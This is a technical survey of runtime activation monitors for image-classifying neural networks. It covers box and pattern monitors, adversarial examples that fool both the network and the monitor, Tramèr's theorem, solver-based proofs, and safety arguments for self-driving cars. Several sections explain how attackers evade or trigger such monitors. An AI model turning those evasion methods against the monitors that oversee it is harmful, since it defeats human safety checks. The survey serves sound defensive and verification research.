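Henzinger and colleagues also replaced the boxes with octagons. Octagons need limits for each pair of neurons, and a layer of 40 neurons has 780 pairs, so they take much more work to store and check. The researchers expected octagons to detect more novelties and raise more false alarms than boxes in the same layer. Boxes in four layers detected more novelties and raised fewer false alarms than octagons in one layer, and took 2 seconds instead of 121. This comparison changes both the shape and the number of layers, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the shape, but it suggests that extra layers are a better use of computing time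 than octagons, at least for detecting unknown digits. Balls were too coarse, because a ball has the same radius in every direction while neurons have very different ranges.

### Boxes for correct and incorrect behaviour

The original box monitor ignores the training images that the network misclassifies. Wu and colleagues use them to build a second set of boxes. For each class, one set covers the activations of images correctly assigned to it, and the other covers those of images wrongly assigned to it. The monitor then has three possible verdicts:

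- It accepts an activation that lies only in a box for correct behaviour.
- It reports uncertainty if the activation lies in boxes of both kinds.
- It rejects everything else, including activations that lie only in a box for incorrect behaviour.

If the surrounding system rejects uncertain inputs, the second set of boxes shrinks the accepted region, but correct predictions in the overlap also cause false alarms.

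Once the two sets stop overlapping, the second set doesn't affect the decision, because the monitor would reject everything in it anyway. Wu and colleagues found that the number of uncertain verdicts was usually zero, or fell to zero with enough clusters. In those cases, the boxes for incorrect behaviour are useful mainly during design, when an overlap indicates that the abstraction is too coarse or that the network separates the classes poorly.

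Boxes around ordinary mistakes may also miss many attacks. The MNIST network classified 99.76% of the 60,000 training images correctly, leaving about 144 mistakes, or roughly 14 per predicted class. An attacker can look for an error whose activations resemble none of them. Sperl and colleagues also found evidence that adversarial examples and ordinary mistakes produce different activations.

### What "provably robust" means

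*Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns* (Cheng, 2020) describes a monitor designed to reduce false alarms, though its name could suggest resistance to attack. An ordinary monitor had given too many false alarms on a laboratory race track, and Cheng names tiny changes in lighting as one possible cause.

Cheng's solution is to widen the abstraction by a calculated amount:

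1. Take a training image and let every pixel vary by up to Δ.
2. Calculate, layer by layer, a range that is certain to contain each neuron's value. The upper end of a weighted sum uses the highest possible value of every input with a positive weight and the lowest of every input with a negative weight. The lower end does the reverse.
3. Add these ranges to the abstraction in place of the single recorded vector. A box grows until it contains the whole range. A pattern monitor stores both 0 and 1 for a neuron whose range crosses the threshold between off and on.

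This calculation, called bound propagation, never makes a range too narrow, but it often makes one too wide because it treats the neurons as independent. For example, if two neurons both equal the same pixel value, which is between 0 and 1, their difference is always 0, but bound propagation gives it a range from −1 to 1.

The monitor is therefore guaranteed never to warn about an input within Δ of a training input. Cheng's construction builds one abstraction from the whole training set, without using labels or predictions, and the monitor compares every new activation against it. The network on the race track computes waypoints, so it has no predicted class for the monitor to use.

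Applied to a classifier in this form, the guarantee helps an attacker. The monitor is certain to miss every adversarial example made by changing a training image by at most Δ per pixel (an ℓ∞ budget of up to Δ), because it cannot warn about an image within Δ of a training image. In the worked example, lowering every pixel by 0.003 changes the vector of one class A training image from (2.1, 2.1) to (1.8, 1.8). The network now predicts B, and a monitor built with Δ = 0.003 must accept the image.

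A per-class version of the monitor would not be certain to accept the altered image. The image's activation would lie in the widened abstraction of A, but the monitor would check the activation against the abstraction of B. Widening would still help the attacker. With Δ = 0.003, every bound in the example moves outwards by 0.3, and the smallest successful change against the two small boxes falls from 0.016 to 0.013.

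Cheng can also apply the perturbation to a hidden layer instead of the image. The guarantee then covers inputs whose values in that layer are within Δ of a training input's, but doesn't directly limit the change in pixels.

In the laboratory test, the new way of building the monitor reduced its false alarm rate from 0.62% to 0.125%. The monitor detected darkness, a construction site and ice on the track about as often as before. Cheng doesn't report testing it under attack, so "robust" here means only that small disturbances don't trigger warnings.

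### Smaller regions and harder searches

A defence can lower an attack's success rate by hiding the gradients that the attack follows, without removing any of the errors that the monitor accepts. Vashagh and Razavi-Far warn that this effect, known as gradient masking, can make a detector look more robust than it is. SafetyNet's coarse activation codes masked gradients, and an attack on a smooth copy of the system overcame this.

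Tightening a pattern monitor makes it harder to tell why an attack failed. Using two bits per neuron shrinks the accepted region, but the monitor's decision still provides no gradient. A standard attack might then fail because no suitable image exists within the budget or because the attack had no gradient to follow. Testing with several different attacks, including some that don't need gradients, gives better evidence than a single failure.

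An attacker may be able to get past a tighter monitor by trial and error, without following a gradient through it. *Neural Fingerprints for Adversarial Attack Detection* (2024) describes an attacker who has a copy of a fixed detector that catches 99.9% of adversarial examples. The attacker produces a few thousand unrelated examples, tests them offline and submits only those that pass. With 3,000 independent attempts, about three should pass, and the chance that at least one does is 95%. This works for an attacker who can use any image, but one who has to disguise a particular image has fewer chances.

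The paper proposes choosing a detector at random from a very large family for each input, so that an offline test no longer predicts the result. This does not reduce the number of wrong answers that each detector accepts.

### What a robust detector would imply

Tramèr (2021) proved in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* that a detector resistant to all attacks within a distance ε can be turned into a classifier resistant to all attacks within ε/2. A classifier with an activation monitor counts as a detector because it either gives a label or rejects the input.

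The detector is robust on an image if it meets two conditions. It must accept the unaltered image and label it correctly, and it must either reject or correctly label every altered version within ε. The second condition is called monitored robustness. The first counts false alarms against the detector, so it can't succeed by rejecting everything.

The new classifier handles an input in two steps:

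1. Run the detector. If it accepts the input, return its label.
2. If it rejects the input, search all images within ε/2 for one that the detector accepts, and return that image's label. If there is none, return a random label.

Suppose an attacker moves a clean image x by at most ε/2 to x̂. If the detector accepts x̂, the label is correct, because x̂ is within ε of x. If the detector rejects x̂, the search will find an image that the detector accepts, because x itself is within ε/2 of x̂. If the search finds a different image x′, its label is also correct, because x′ is within ε/2 of x̂ and therefore within ε of x.

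The argument works for any distance measure that satisfies the triangle inequality, which says that a direct route is never longer than a detour. It doesn't cover adversarial patches, where an attacker changes one area of the image, because the usual measure of a patch's size doesn't satisfy the inequality. The classifier needs no training data beyond what the detector used. But the search in the second step is usually intractable for a neural network, so the classifier may exist only in theory.

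Tramèr also proved the converse, that a classifier robust within ε/2 can be turned into a detector robust within ε, though this too requires a search that may be intractable. The option to reject can therefore double the perturbation size that a system withstands, but it does not remove the basic difficulty.

Tramèr used the theorem to check published claims by converting the results of 14 detectors into the classifiers they imply. Twelve of these classifiers would have been far more robust than the best known ones. One of the 12 came from NIC, a detector by Ma and colleagues that examines every layer. Its CIFAR-10 results imply a classifier that is right on at least 96% of images under attacks of up to 2/255, when the best known classifier achieved 85%. Tramèr thinks such results arise mainly because most designers tested only fixed attacks, which were not built to fool the detector.

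A similar calculation applies to a box monitor. Suppose boxes on an ordinary CIFAR-10 network made it robust, in Tramèr's sense, to perturbations of up to 8/255 on 90% of images. Combining the boxes with a search would then give a classifier that is right on 90% of images at up to 4/255. In 2021, the best classifiers trained specifically to resist attacks, without extra data, achieved about 79%. The box monitor would have beaten them using two comparisons per neuron, with no retraining or new data.

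This doesn't prove that such a monitor is impossible. The implied classifier could owe its advantage to the computationally intensive search, and nobody has ruled out that unlimited computing at runtime could make classifiers more robust. Tramèr considers this unlikely, because the evidence suggests that a lack of data limits robustness more than a lack of computing power. Many of the surveyed detectors apply a simple statistical test to a network's hidden values, and box and pattern monitors are just as simple. Tramèr would find it particularly surprising if such statistical tests led to robust classifiers.

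### Tests against informed attackers since 2024

Newer detectors have done better than chance against attackers who know about them, though their designers carried out the tests. *Detecting Adversarial Data using Perturbation Forgery* (2024) reports an average AUROC of 0.91 on CIFAR-10 for attacks that target the classifier and the detector together, with a budget of 4/255. Tramèr's check requires the miss and false-alarm rates at a fixed threshold, so it can't be applied to this figure. The test also gives equal weight to fooling the classifier and the detector, and a different weighting might work better for the attacker.

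Vashagh and Razavi-Far train a second network, the verifier, on attacks designed to fool both it and the classifier. The verifier estimates the probability of the class the classifier predicted and rejects the prediction if this probability is too low. They set the threshold so that about 5% of clean images cause false alarms. Their attackers have full knowledge of the system, and the table shows how many of the successful attacks on the classifier also pass the verifier.

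| Data set | Three ℓ∞ attacks, budget 8/255 | ℓ2 attack, budget 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 57–58% | 96% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 56–57% | 95% |
| STL-10 (larger photographs) | 51% | 38% |

The verifier was trained on only one of the three ℓ∞ attacks, but the other two did no better against it. It was also clearly better than four simpler detectors that Vashagh and Razavi-Far attacked directly, including one based on activations. Even so, more than half of the inputs from the ℓ∞ attacks passed the verifier.

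The much higher rates for the ℓ2 attack on the first two data sets partly reflect a larger budget. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, so changing all of them by 8/255 gives an ℓ2 distance of only 1.74, well below the ℓ2 attack's budget of 3.0. The verifier was also trained only on ℓ∞ attacks, so the results don't separate the effect of the larger budget from that of the change of norm.

These figures are at least consistent with Tramèr's theorem. On CIFAR-10, the classifier gets about 7% of clean images wrong, the verifier rejects about 5.5%, and about 57% of ℓ∞ attacks pass. If none of these failures overlap, the system is robust on about 30% of images at 8/255. The theorem would then imply a classifier with about 30% robust accuracy at 4/255, and existing classifiers do far better than that.

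A detector with an AUROC of 0.91 can still miss many attacks. In the ℓ2 test on STL-10, the verifier's AUROC was 0.88, but it caught only 62% of the attacks at a false alarm rate of 5% on clean images. Another detector with a similar AUROC could have a different detection rate.

Vashagh and Razavi-Far also trained a verifier without activation patterns. Most of the improvement came from training the verifier against attacks on itself, while the patterns mainly improved its accuracy on clean images.

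## Can it be proved that no such input exists?

For a small network, a solver can prove that no altered version of a given image within a given perturbation budget both fools the network and passes the monitor. The proof covers every attack within the budget, including those not yet invented. However, most published proofs about activation patterns establish a different property, and a monitor with that property can still miss attacks.

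### The property to prove

Take an image x whose correct class is y. In the notation of the joint attack, with f for the prediction, φ for the watched-layer values and A for the abstractions, monitored robustness at x is the statement

for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε: f(x′) = y or φ(x′) ∉ A(f(x′)).

A proof must show that every image within the budget either receives the correct label or fails the monitor's check. This is true exactly when the joint attack on x has no solution. Here y counts as the correct label for every image within the budget, which is reasonable only while ε is small.

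Tramèr also requires the system to label the unaltered image correctly, so a false alarm counts as a failure. The "robust risk with detection" is the expected share of images for which the system fails either requirement. Each proof covers one image, so an engineer must run the solver on many test images to estimate this share.

### What the solver looks for

The solver searches for a counterexample. It runs a separate query for each wrong class t and each box of that class. A query asks whether there are pixel and neuron values that meet four conditions:

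1. Every pixel of x′ is within ε of the same pixel of x.
2. Every neuron has the value that the network would compute for it from the previous layer.
3. Every watched neuron is within its interval in the chosen box.
4. Class t has the highest score.

If a query has a solution, its pixel values form an image that the network assigns to t and the monitor accepts, so the solver has found a joint attack. If no query has a solution, the system is robust at x. With ten classes and three boxes per class, one image takes 27 queries.

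For an ℓ∞ budget, all of these conditions are linear except the network's ReLU functions. The solver splits each ReLU into two cases. Either the neuron's weighted sum is at most zero and its value is zero, or the sum is positive and the value equals the sum. Once the solver has chosen a case for every neuron, the whole query is linear and standard methods can answer it quickly.

The problem is hard because there are so many combinations of neurons being on or off. In *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Joint Classification and Multiple Explicit Detection Classes*, Baharlouei, Sheikholeslami and colleagues (2022) call a neuron unstable if the known bounds on its sum allow it to be on or off. With N unstable neurons, the solver may have to examine 2^N combinations. A monitor's box can remove some of them, because a neuron with a positive lower limit must be on.

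For a pattern monitor, the third condition requires the pattern of the watched neurons to differ from a recorded word in at most γ positions. Requiring an exact match to one word simplifies the query because it fixes the state of every watched neuron, but a class may have thousands of recorded words.

Bound propagation, which Cheng used to widen a monitor's abstraction, can sometimes settle a query without splitting. If the range it gives for even one watched neuron lies entirely outside that neuron's interval in the box, no image within the budget can produce activations inside the box. If every range overlaps its neuron's interval, the query remains open, and solvers such as β-CROWN split unstable neurons and recalculate the bounds for each case.

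### Two certified budgets

In the worked example, every pixel of the class A image is 0.5, and its hidden vector is (2.2, 2.2). If no pixel changes by more than ε, the sum of each group of 100 pixels changes by at most 100ε, so both hidden neurons stay between 2.2 − 100ε and 2.2 + 100ε. For ε below 0.022, both neurons must be on, so the solver doesn't need to split either one into on and off cases.

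Suppose the monitor has a single box for class B, from 0.5 to 3 on both neurons. The only query is whether the attacker can reach a vector in this box with h1 + h2 below 4. The smallest sum the attacker can reach is 4.4 − 200ε. This is at least 4 when ε is at most 0.002, so the network always predicts A up to that budget. For any larger ε, a miss exists just below (2, 2).

We can split the box into two, one with h1 in [0.5, 0.6] and h2 in [2.8, 3], and the other its mirror image. Reaching either box takes a change of 0.016 per pixel, so no miss exists below ε = 0.016.

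The smaller boxes also reject more good predictions, such as a genuine image of class B with the vector (1.5, 1.5), which the single box accepts. Al Makdah, Katewa and Pasqualetti (2021), in *Robust Adversarial Classification via Abstaining*, found that this kind of trade-off doesn't depend on how the monitor draws its boundaries. They showed that a two-class classifier with an option to abstain can become more robust only by performing worse on ordinary inputs, and they observed the same trade-off numerically on MNIST.

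### Proofs for whole activation patterns

A proof for a small perturbation budget covers only images very similar to the original. Geng, Le and colleagues compared all pairs of MNIST images showing the same digit in *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications* (2022). Even the most similar pairs differed in the ℓ∞ norm by much more than 0.05, the largest budget in a 2021 competition for neural-network solvers. Proofs at that budget around the training images would therefore not cover a newly written digit.

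Geng and colleagues instead use an activation pattern to define the set of inputs that a proof covers. Each class has one pattern, which can include neurons from every hidden layer. They construct it in three steps:

1. Run the training images of the class through the network.
2. For each neuron, calculate the share of these images that switch it on.
3. Require the neuron to be on if this share is at least δ, and off if it is at most 1 − δ. Otherwise, leave the neuron free.

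At δ = 1.0, the pattern fixes only the neurons that behave the same way for every training image of the class. Lowering δ fixes more neurons, which makes the pattern stricter. Geng and colleagues define δ as the share of a class that should follow the whole pattern, but their construction applies it to each neuron separately. Different images deviate on different neurons, so at δ = 0.99 far fewer than 99% of images follow the whole pattern. The table shows their figures summed over the ten digits in the MNIST test set of 10,000 images.

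| δ | Images that follow their own digit's pattern | Cases of an image following another digit's pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 9,749 | 208 |
| 0.99 | 7,815 | 24 |
| 0.95 | 2,924 | 1 |
| 0.90 | 778 | 0 |

Geng and colleagues then used Marabou, a solver for neural networks, to check whether the network assigns class i to every input that follows the pattern of class i. Their MNIST networks had four or six layers of 256 neurons, and they stopped Marabou after 10 minutes.

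One experiment used a single image of the digit 1, with a budget of 0.2. When the altered image did not have to follow a pattern, Marabou found images that the network misclassified as three of the nine other digits, and it timed out on the remaining six. When the altered image had to follow the δ = 1.0 pattern, Marabou ruled out misclassification as two of the nine. For each of the other seven, it either found a misclassified image that followed the pattern or timed out.

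At δ = 0.99, Marabou ruled out all nine other digits, both with a perturbation budget and without one. The result without a budget means that no input in the entire input space follows this pattern and receives a label other than 1. The pattern covers 959 of the 1,135 test images of the digit 1, or 84%.

Geng and colleagues also tested seven images with known adversarial examples in the competition's benchmarks. They checked each image against nine wrong digits, which makes 63 queries. The totals below are counted from their results.

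| Budget and pattern | Ruled out | Misclassified input found | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε = 0.05, δ = 1.0 | 33 | 10 | 20 |
| ε = 0.05, δ = 0.99 | 63 | 0 | 0 |
| ε = 0.3, δ = 0.99 | 57 | 1 | 5 |

At δ = 1.0, nine of the 20 timeouts came from the only image tested on the six-layer network. The δ = 0.99 pattern removed all nine, even at the larger budget.

The CIFAR-10 experiment used a convolutional network with 2,568 ReLU neurons and a time limit of 30 minutes. There was no pattern at δ = 1.0. The experiment covered seven images, each checked against only one wrong class. The table shows how many proofs succeeded.

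| ε | δ = 0.99 | δ = 0.95 | δ = 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.012 | 4 of 7 (1 timeout) | 5 of 7 | 6 of 7 |
| 0.024 | 2 of 7 | 2 of 7 (2 timeouts) | 5 of 7 |
| 0.12 | 0 of 7 (1 timeout) | 2 of 7 | 3 of 7 |

Proving three of seven cases at ε = 0.12 is notable because this budget, about 31/255, is nearly four times the common limit for attacks on CIFAR-10. But the result applies only to altered images that follow the strict δ = 0.9 pattern. Geng and colleagues don't report how many real photographs follow it. On MNIST, only 8% of test images followed the pattern of their own digit at this setting.

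### The misses that these proofs allow

Write P_i for the pattern of class i. The proved property is

x follows P_i ⟹ f(x) = i.

A per-class monitor built from these patterns accepts an input x if x follows P_f(x), the pattern of the predicted class. Suppose an image of class j follows P_i and the network assigns it to class i. The monitor accepts the image and so misses the error. This error is consistent with the proved property, which requires the network to assign the label i to any input that follows P_i.

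To exclude the miss, the engineer would need to prove

x follows P_i ⟹ the correct class of x is i.

A solver can't check that no such input exists in the entire input space, because the network's equations don't contain the correct class of each input. In monitored robustness, the correct class comes from the label of an image x and the assumption that all images within the perturbation budget of x share that label.

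For the seven images, Geng and colleagues used a version of their property that includes a budget. This version still doesn't exclude misses, because it checks the pattern of the correct class.

| Condition on the altered image x′ | Query by Geng and colleagues | Query for monitored robustness |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from x, an image of class y | at most ε | at most ε |
| Network's prediction | a wrong class t | a wrong class t |
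| Pattern that x′ follows | P_y | P_t |

An attack usually changes both the prediction and the activations. If x′ leaves the pattern of y and enters the pattern of t, it doesn't count as a counterexample for Geng and colleagues, but it passes a per-class monitor when the network predicts t.

The worked example shows that a miss can exist even when both classes have the proved property, with boxes taking the place of patterns. Every vector in A's box has a sum of at least 4.2, so the network always predicts A there. Every vector in B's two small boxes has a sum of at most 3.6, so the network always predicts B there. But the attacker can change the class A image by 0.016 per pixel so that its vector becomes (0.6, 2.8), which is in one of B's boxes, and the monitor accepts the wrong label.

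The example also satisfies a property that Geng and colleagues call non-ambiguity, which means that no input can follow the patterns of two classes at once. They proved it for all pairs of MNIST digits at δ = 0.99, but at δ = 1.0 they could construct an input that followed both patterns of any pair. Under non-ambiguity, an attacker can still move an input into another class's pattern, but the input must first leave the pattern of the correct class.

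These proofs can still make monitored robustness easier to check. If the solver has already shown that every input following P_t receives the label t, it can omit the condition on the class scores and check only whether any image within the budget can follow P_t.

Some ordinary images also follow the wrong digit's pattern. At δ = 0.99, this happened with 24 images in the MNIST test set, and the monitor misses the error if the network also predicts that wrong digit. Geng and colleagues show examples of such misses and argue that in many of them the official label looks wrong to a person. Ambiguous handwriting may explain these misses, but it wouldn't explain one where an attacker starts with a clear digit. At this setting, the monitor would reject about 22% of all test images.

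### Loosening a pattern without losing the proof

Geng, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications*, reduced such rejections by removing requirements that the proof doesn't need. They started from the δ = 0.99 pattern, removed the requirement on one neuron at a time, and reran the proof with Marabou. If the proof failed or took more than five minutes, they put the requirement back. Adding a requirement can only shrink the set of inputs that follow a pattern, so a proof for a looser pattern also holds for every stricter version of it.

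They report detailed results for three digits, using a network with four layers of 256 neurons.

| Digit | Fixed neurons, before → after | Test images covered, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 751 → 480 | 71.5% → 98.8% |
| 1 | 745 → 491 | 70.1% → 98.6% |
| 4 | 712 → 506 | 75.2% → 97.5% |

The improvement is large, but its exact size is uncertain because the starting coverage for digit 1 is given as 70%, while the 2022 paper reported 84% at the same δ.

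This procedure calls the solver once for each fixed neuron. For digit 0, that is 751 calls, which would take about 63 hours if every call ran to the time limit. A faster version frees randomly chosen groups of neurons. It needed 25 to 33 calls per digit, and its patterns covered 93–94% of test images.

A monitor with a looser pattern raises fewer false alarms but also gives an attacker more inputs to aim for. *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications* estimates that the set of inputs that follow the pattern grew by a factor of a million to a billion. In the worked example, an engineer could raise the upper limit of 0.6 in B's small boxes to 0.9. Every vector in them would have a sum of at most 3.9, so the network would still predict B throughout both boxes. But the attacker would need a change of only 0.013 per pixel instead of 0.016.

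In the same paper, Geng and colleagues also tested attacks on VGG-19, a large network for classifying photographs. They had no proofs for its patterns because the network was too large for the solver. They took images that the network classified correctly and that followed the pattern of their class, and made 100 adversarial examples from each. None still followed the original class's pattern. However, a per-class monitor would compare them with the pattern of the wrongly predicted class, which the experiment didn't do.

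### Rules for a single layer

*Property Inference for Deep Neural Networks* (Gopinath, Converse and colleagues, 2019) describes layer properties, which are patterns in the neurons of one layer and so are closer to what an activation monitor reads. Gopinath and colleagues record which neurons in the layer are on for many inputs and train a decision tree to predict the network's output from these states. Each path through the tree that leads to a single output is a candidate rule. They then use Reluplex, another solver, to check whether the rule holds for every possible input.

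They also derive input properties, which fix whether neurons are on or off from the first layer up to some later layer, including every neuron that feeds into a fixed one. This makes the network's calculations up to that point linear. The matching inputs therefore form a convex region, so a blend of any two of them also matches. Such a region can contain little beyond one image and its near copies. A layer property combines many of these regions and can cover the same digit written in different ways.

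Some of the proofs failed on a small MNIST network with ten layers of ten neurons. Reluplex then returned inputs that followed the pattern but received a different label from the training images with that pattern, so a pattern does not always determine the class.

A proof can establish that a network gives every input in a region the same label, even when that label is wrong. Gopinath and colleagues took an image of a handwritten 1 that the network had classified as a 2, extracted an input property from it, and calculated an interval for every pixel. Any image within these intervals also receives the label 2, so they could generate many more errors like the original. They propose using such images to find the cause of the mistake and retrain the network.

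When a network is too large for a proof, Gopinath and colleagues suggest requiring the rule to hold with at least a chosen probability. An engineer can estimate this probability on test data, but its value depends on how the inputs are distributed. An attacker can look for the exceptions, so a high probability doesn't rule out a successful attack.

### Classifiers trained to reject

Researchers have proved "correct or rejected" for a different kind of system, in which rejection is an extra output class. In 2021, Sheikholeslami, Lotfi and Kolter, in *Provably robust classification of adversarial examples with detection*, trained a classifier and its reject option together. If a is the reject class, the proof has to show for every wrong class k that

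max(score(y) − score(k), score(a) − score(k)) ≥ 0

for all images within the budget. A wrong class then never scores higher than both the correct class and the reject class.

The training objective has three parts. The first rewards correct labels on unaltered images, and the second rewards them under the worst possible perturbation. The third also uses the worst perturbation, but rewards the network for either giving the correct label or rejecting the image. Calculating the worst case exactly at every training step would take too long, so Sheikholeslami and colleagues use bound propagation to calculate bounds on it instead. The network can therefore learn weights that make these bounds tight enough for a proof.

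| CIFAR-10 budget | Error rate on unaltered images | Images without a guarantee, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 55.6% | 63.63% |
| 16/255 | 66.37% | 67.92% |

For at least 36% of the images, it is proved that no attack within a budget of 8/255 produces an accepted wrong label. This guarantee is much stronger than a detection rate against a few known attacks, but the classifier labels only 44% of unaltered images correctly.

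Baharlouei and colleagues improved the method by using several reject classes. Adding classes alone didn't help, because the network assigned all adversarial examples to a few of them. They therefore added a term to the training objective that encourages the network to use every reject class. They report that, compared with using one reject class, the share of images with a guarantee rose by more than 5% on CIFAR-10 and 2% on MNIST.

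In principle, a network with several reject classes is equivalent to one with a single reject class and an extra layer that merges them. But bound propagation becomes less precise with each layer. In a small experiment with 400 points, it certified 14 points through two reject classes and failed on 13. For the equivalent network with the extra layer, it certified only 8 through the reject class and failed on 21. The same loss of precision affects bound propagation on activation monitors, since the watched layer is usually near the end of the network, where the ranges it computes are wide.

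These results don't transfer to a monitor that uses boxes or patterns recorded from a finished network, because that network wasn't trained to keep its bounds tight.

### How large the network can be

The solvers in these studies reached their limits on networks that are small by current standards. Gopinath and colleagues also examined a drone collision-avoidance network with only 300 hidden neurons. It reads a few sensor values instead of an image, yet Reluplex failed to prove one property directly within 12 hours. They then used layer patterns to split the problem into smaller ones that they could run in parallel. One part finished in an hour, and the longest job in the other took 2 hours and 10 minutes.

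The largest network for which the 2022 study produced proofs was the CIFAR-10 classifier, with 2,568 ReLU neurons. In 2024, *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications* stated that proofs were currently impossible for the last part of VGG-19 (8,192 neurons).

The difficulty of a proof depends on how many neurons are unstable, so the total number of neurons is only a rough guide. A larger budget makes more neurons unstable, while a pattern that fixes neurons throughout the network leaves the solver fewer cases to check. This is why Marabou could prove a property of the digit 1 for the entire input space with a pattern, but timed out on most queries for a single image without one. A monitor that reads one late layer helps the solver much less because it leaves all the earlier neurons free. Proving monitored robustness for it could therefore be harder than the proofs by Geng and colleagues on a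 network of the same size.

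## What may a safety argument claim for such a monitor?

A safety argument is a reasoned case, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It can include an activation monitor as a way to flag some unfamiliar inputs and, with an additional proof, to limit what the network outputs for inputs the monitor accepts. The monitor doesn't count as an independent check on the network, because an attacker can defeat both with the same altered image.

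### Detection and response

In safety engineering, a barrier is a measure that keeps an error from becoming an accident. It must detect the error, trigger a safe response, and keep working when the component it guards fails.

An activation monitor detects errors only indirectly, by warning about unfamiliar activations. In their 2023 tutorial, Cheng and colleagues list four ways an object detector can be wrong. It can overlook an object, report one that doesn't exist, assign the wrong class or get the size wrong. The monitor checks for none of these directly, so it misses some mistakes even without an attack.

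The monitor can also miss errors that begin in another component. In the highway autopilot that Cheng and colleagues examined in 2018, one unit selects the car in front. It receives the lane and the positions of the vehicles that another component has detected, and it outputs either one of those vehicles or "no car in front". If the other component fails to detect the car ahead, the unit receives the same data as it would for an empty lane. It then outputs "no car in front" with familiar activations, so a monitor on this unit has nothing unusual to detect. *Run-Time Monitoring of Machine Learning for Robotic Perception* (2021), a survey, recommends monitoring the whole robotic system, including how its modules interact over time.

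A warning must also come early enough for a safe response. The 2023 tutorial gives the example of a car whose camera system processes ten frames per second. At 108 km/h, the car travels 3 metres between frames, so if a warning comes five frames late, the car has travelled another 15 metres.

Cheng's improved race-track monitor had a false alarm rate of 0.125%. At ten frames per second, that would average 45 false alarms an hour. To filter out isolated false alarms, an engineer could have the car brake only after several warnings in a row. But the car would then react later to real errors, and an attacker would only need to get past the monitor every few frames.

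The right response to a warning depends on the network's role. The Audi network that Cheng and colleagues studied in 2019 was a standby for a conventional system, which first identifies objects and lane markings. Rejecting the standby's output does little harm while the main system works, but once the standby has taken over, a rejection could leave the car without a waypoint to follow. In 2018, Cheng and colleagues suggested a milder response, in which the monitor warns the sensor fusion stage. This stage combines information from several sensors, so it could give the camera network less weight.

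### One perturbation can defeat both

Engineers often multiply failure rates to estimate how well a safety check works. If a network is wrong on 1% of inputs and a separate check misses 1% of its errors, one input in 10,000 leads to an undetected error. This calculation is valid only if the 1% miss rate applies to the errors the network makes in operation.

An attack changes that rate because the monitor reads values that the network computes from the same image. A perturbation that changes the prediction can therefore also bring the activations into the accepted range. The risk then depends on how often an attacker can find and present an image that does both, and that frequency can't be calculated from the two failure rates.

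The monitor and the network may share other causes of failure. If they run on the same processor, one hardware fault can affect both. Cheng and colleagues leave hardware faults to established safety standards such as ISO 26262.

Their tutorial describes three other kinds of check that don't read hidden neurons:

- Redundancy compares the prediction with information from other sensors.
- Domain knowledge rules out implausible results, for example by applying Newton's laws to an object's movement.
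- Temporal consistency compares predictions over time.

A lidar sensor is a more independent check than an activation monitor because altering the camera image doesn't change the lidar's measurements. Other checks can be less independent. A temporal check may read the outputs of the network under attack, so it can miss a perturbation that causes the same error in every frame. A second camera network can also fail on the same image, because adversarial examples often transfer between networks.

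### Test results don't bound an attacker

Suppose a monitor catches all 3,000 wrong predictions in a test. If these errors are a random sample of those that will occur in operation, an engineer can conclude with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below 0.1%. This conclusion doesn't cover attacks, because an attacker doesn't choose errors at random. If the attacker can produce even one image whose wrong prediction the monitor misses, a search may find it, and the attacker can then use that image repeatedly.

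More cautious statistics don't solve this problem. Some monitors assume that each neuron's values follow a Gaussian distribution, in which 99.7% of values lie within three standard deviations of the mean. Cheng and colleagues recommend Chebyshev's inequality instead, because it holds for any distribution with a finite variance. It guarantees that at least 1 − 1/3², or about 89%, of values lie within that range. An engineer can use this to bound how often one neuron causes a false alarm on ordinary inputs. The bound still assumes that new values come from the same distribution, and an attacker can choose inputs that produce values from a different one.

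In 2018, Cheng and colleagues argued that probabilistic claims about detectors based on machine learning are hard to certify because real driving data will differ from the engineers' test data. The same objection applies to their own monitor's miss rate, which is also a probability estimated from test data.

### Forced rejections

Hajj Ibrahim and Nassar describe novelty detection as an additional target for attack, because an attacker may want the monitor to reject an input. Causing a rejection should usually be easier than causing a miss, because a box monitor rejects an input if even one neuron is outside its interval. An attacker who only wants to stop the system also doesn't need to produce a particular prediction.

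An attacker could still shut down a system that has monitored robustness, because rejecting an altered image always counts as a success under that property.

Whether an attacker can cause harm by triggering the monitor depends on how the system responds. A sorting machine can put a rejected item aside for a person to inspect, but a car that brakes sharply on a motorway whenever its monitor raises an alarm gives an attacker a way to cause a collision. The safety argument must show that the response is safe even if an attacker triggers it repeatedly and at moments of their choosing.

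### Proving what the network does with accepted inputs

The strongest case for a monitor comes from assume-guarantee reasoning, in which engineers prove a property under an assumption and check that assumption during operation. Cheng and colleagues applied this method to the Audi network in 2019. Proving the property for all possible images was impractical because the images can have millions of pixels. Such a proof also had to cover images that look nothing like a road, such as those without texture, and these always produced counterexamples that experts rejected as unrealistic.

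They therefore began the proof at the watched layer. Let φ(x) be the watched-layer vector for an image x, and let g be the function that the later layers compute, so the network's output is g(φ(x)). The method has three steps:

1. Record a box B that contains the watched-layer vectors of all the training images.
2. Use a solver to prove that g(v) is safe for every vector v in B.
3. During operation, accept an image x only if φ(x) lies in B.

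If the monitor accepts x, then φ(x) is in B, so the output g(φ(x)) is safe as the engineers defined it. This holds for any x, including an adversarial example made by an attacker who knows the whole system, as long as the attacker can't alter the network, the monitor or the stored box.

The empty space in a box doesn't weaken this conclusion, because the solver checks every vector in the box, including combinations that never occurred in training. A large box only makes the proof harder, since it is more likely to contain an unsafe vector. Cheng and colleagues had this problem with simple boxes, so in some cases they also recorded the smallest and largest difference between neighbouring neurons, which excluded some of the unrealistic combinations.

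### A road bend

Many useful safety properties depend on the scene. Steering far to the left may be correct in one bend but dangerous in another. Cheng and colleagues therefore trained a second component, the input property characterizer, to recognise right-hand bends from the values in the watched layer. The solver then searches the box for a vector that the characterizer classifies as a right-hand bend and that makes the network steer far to the left.

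A simplified example shows what this proves. Suppose the watched layer has two neurons, r and l, which respond to signs of a right-hand and a left-hand bend. In training, r ranged from 0 to 0.6 and l from 0 to 0.5. The later layers compute

steering angle = 40 · (r − l) degrees,

where positive angles are to the right. The characterizer reports a right-hand bend if r is at least 0.3, and "far left" means more than 10 degrees to the left.

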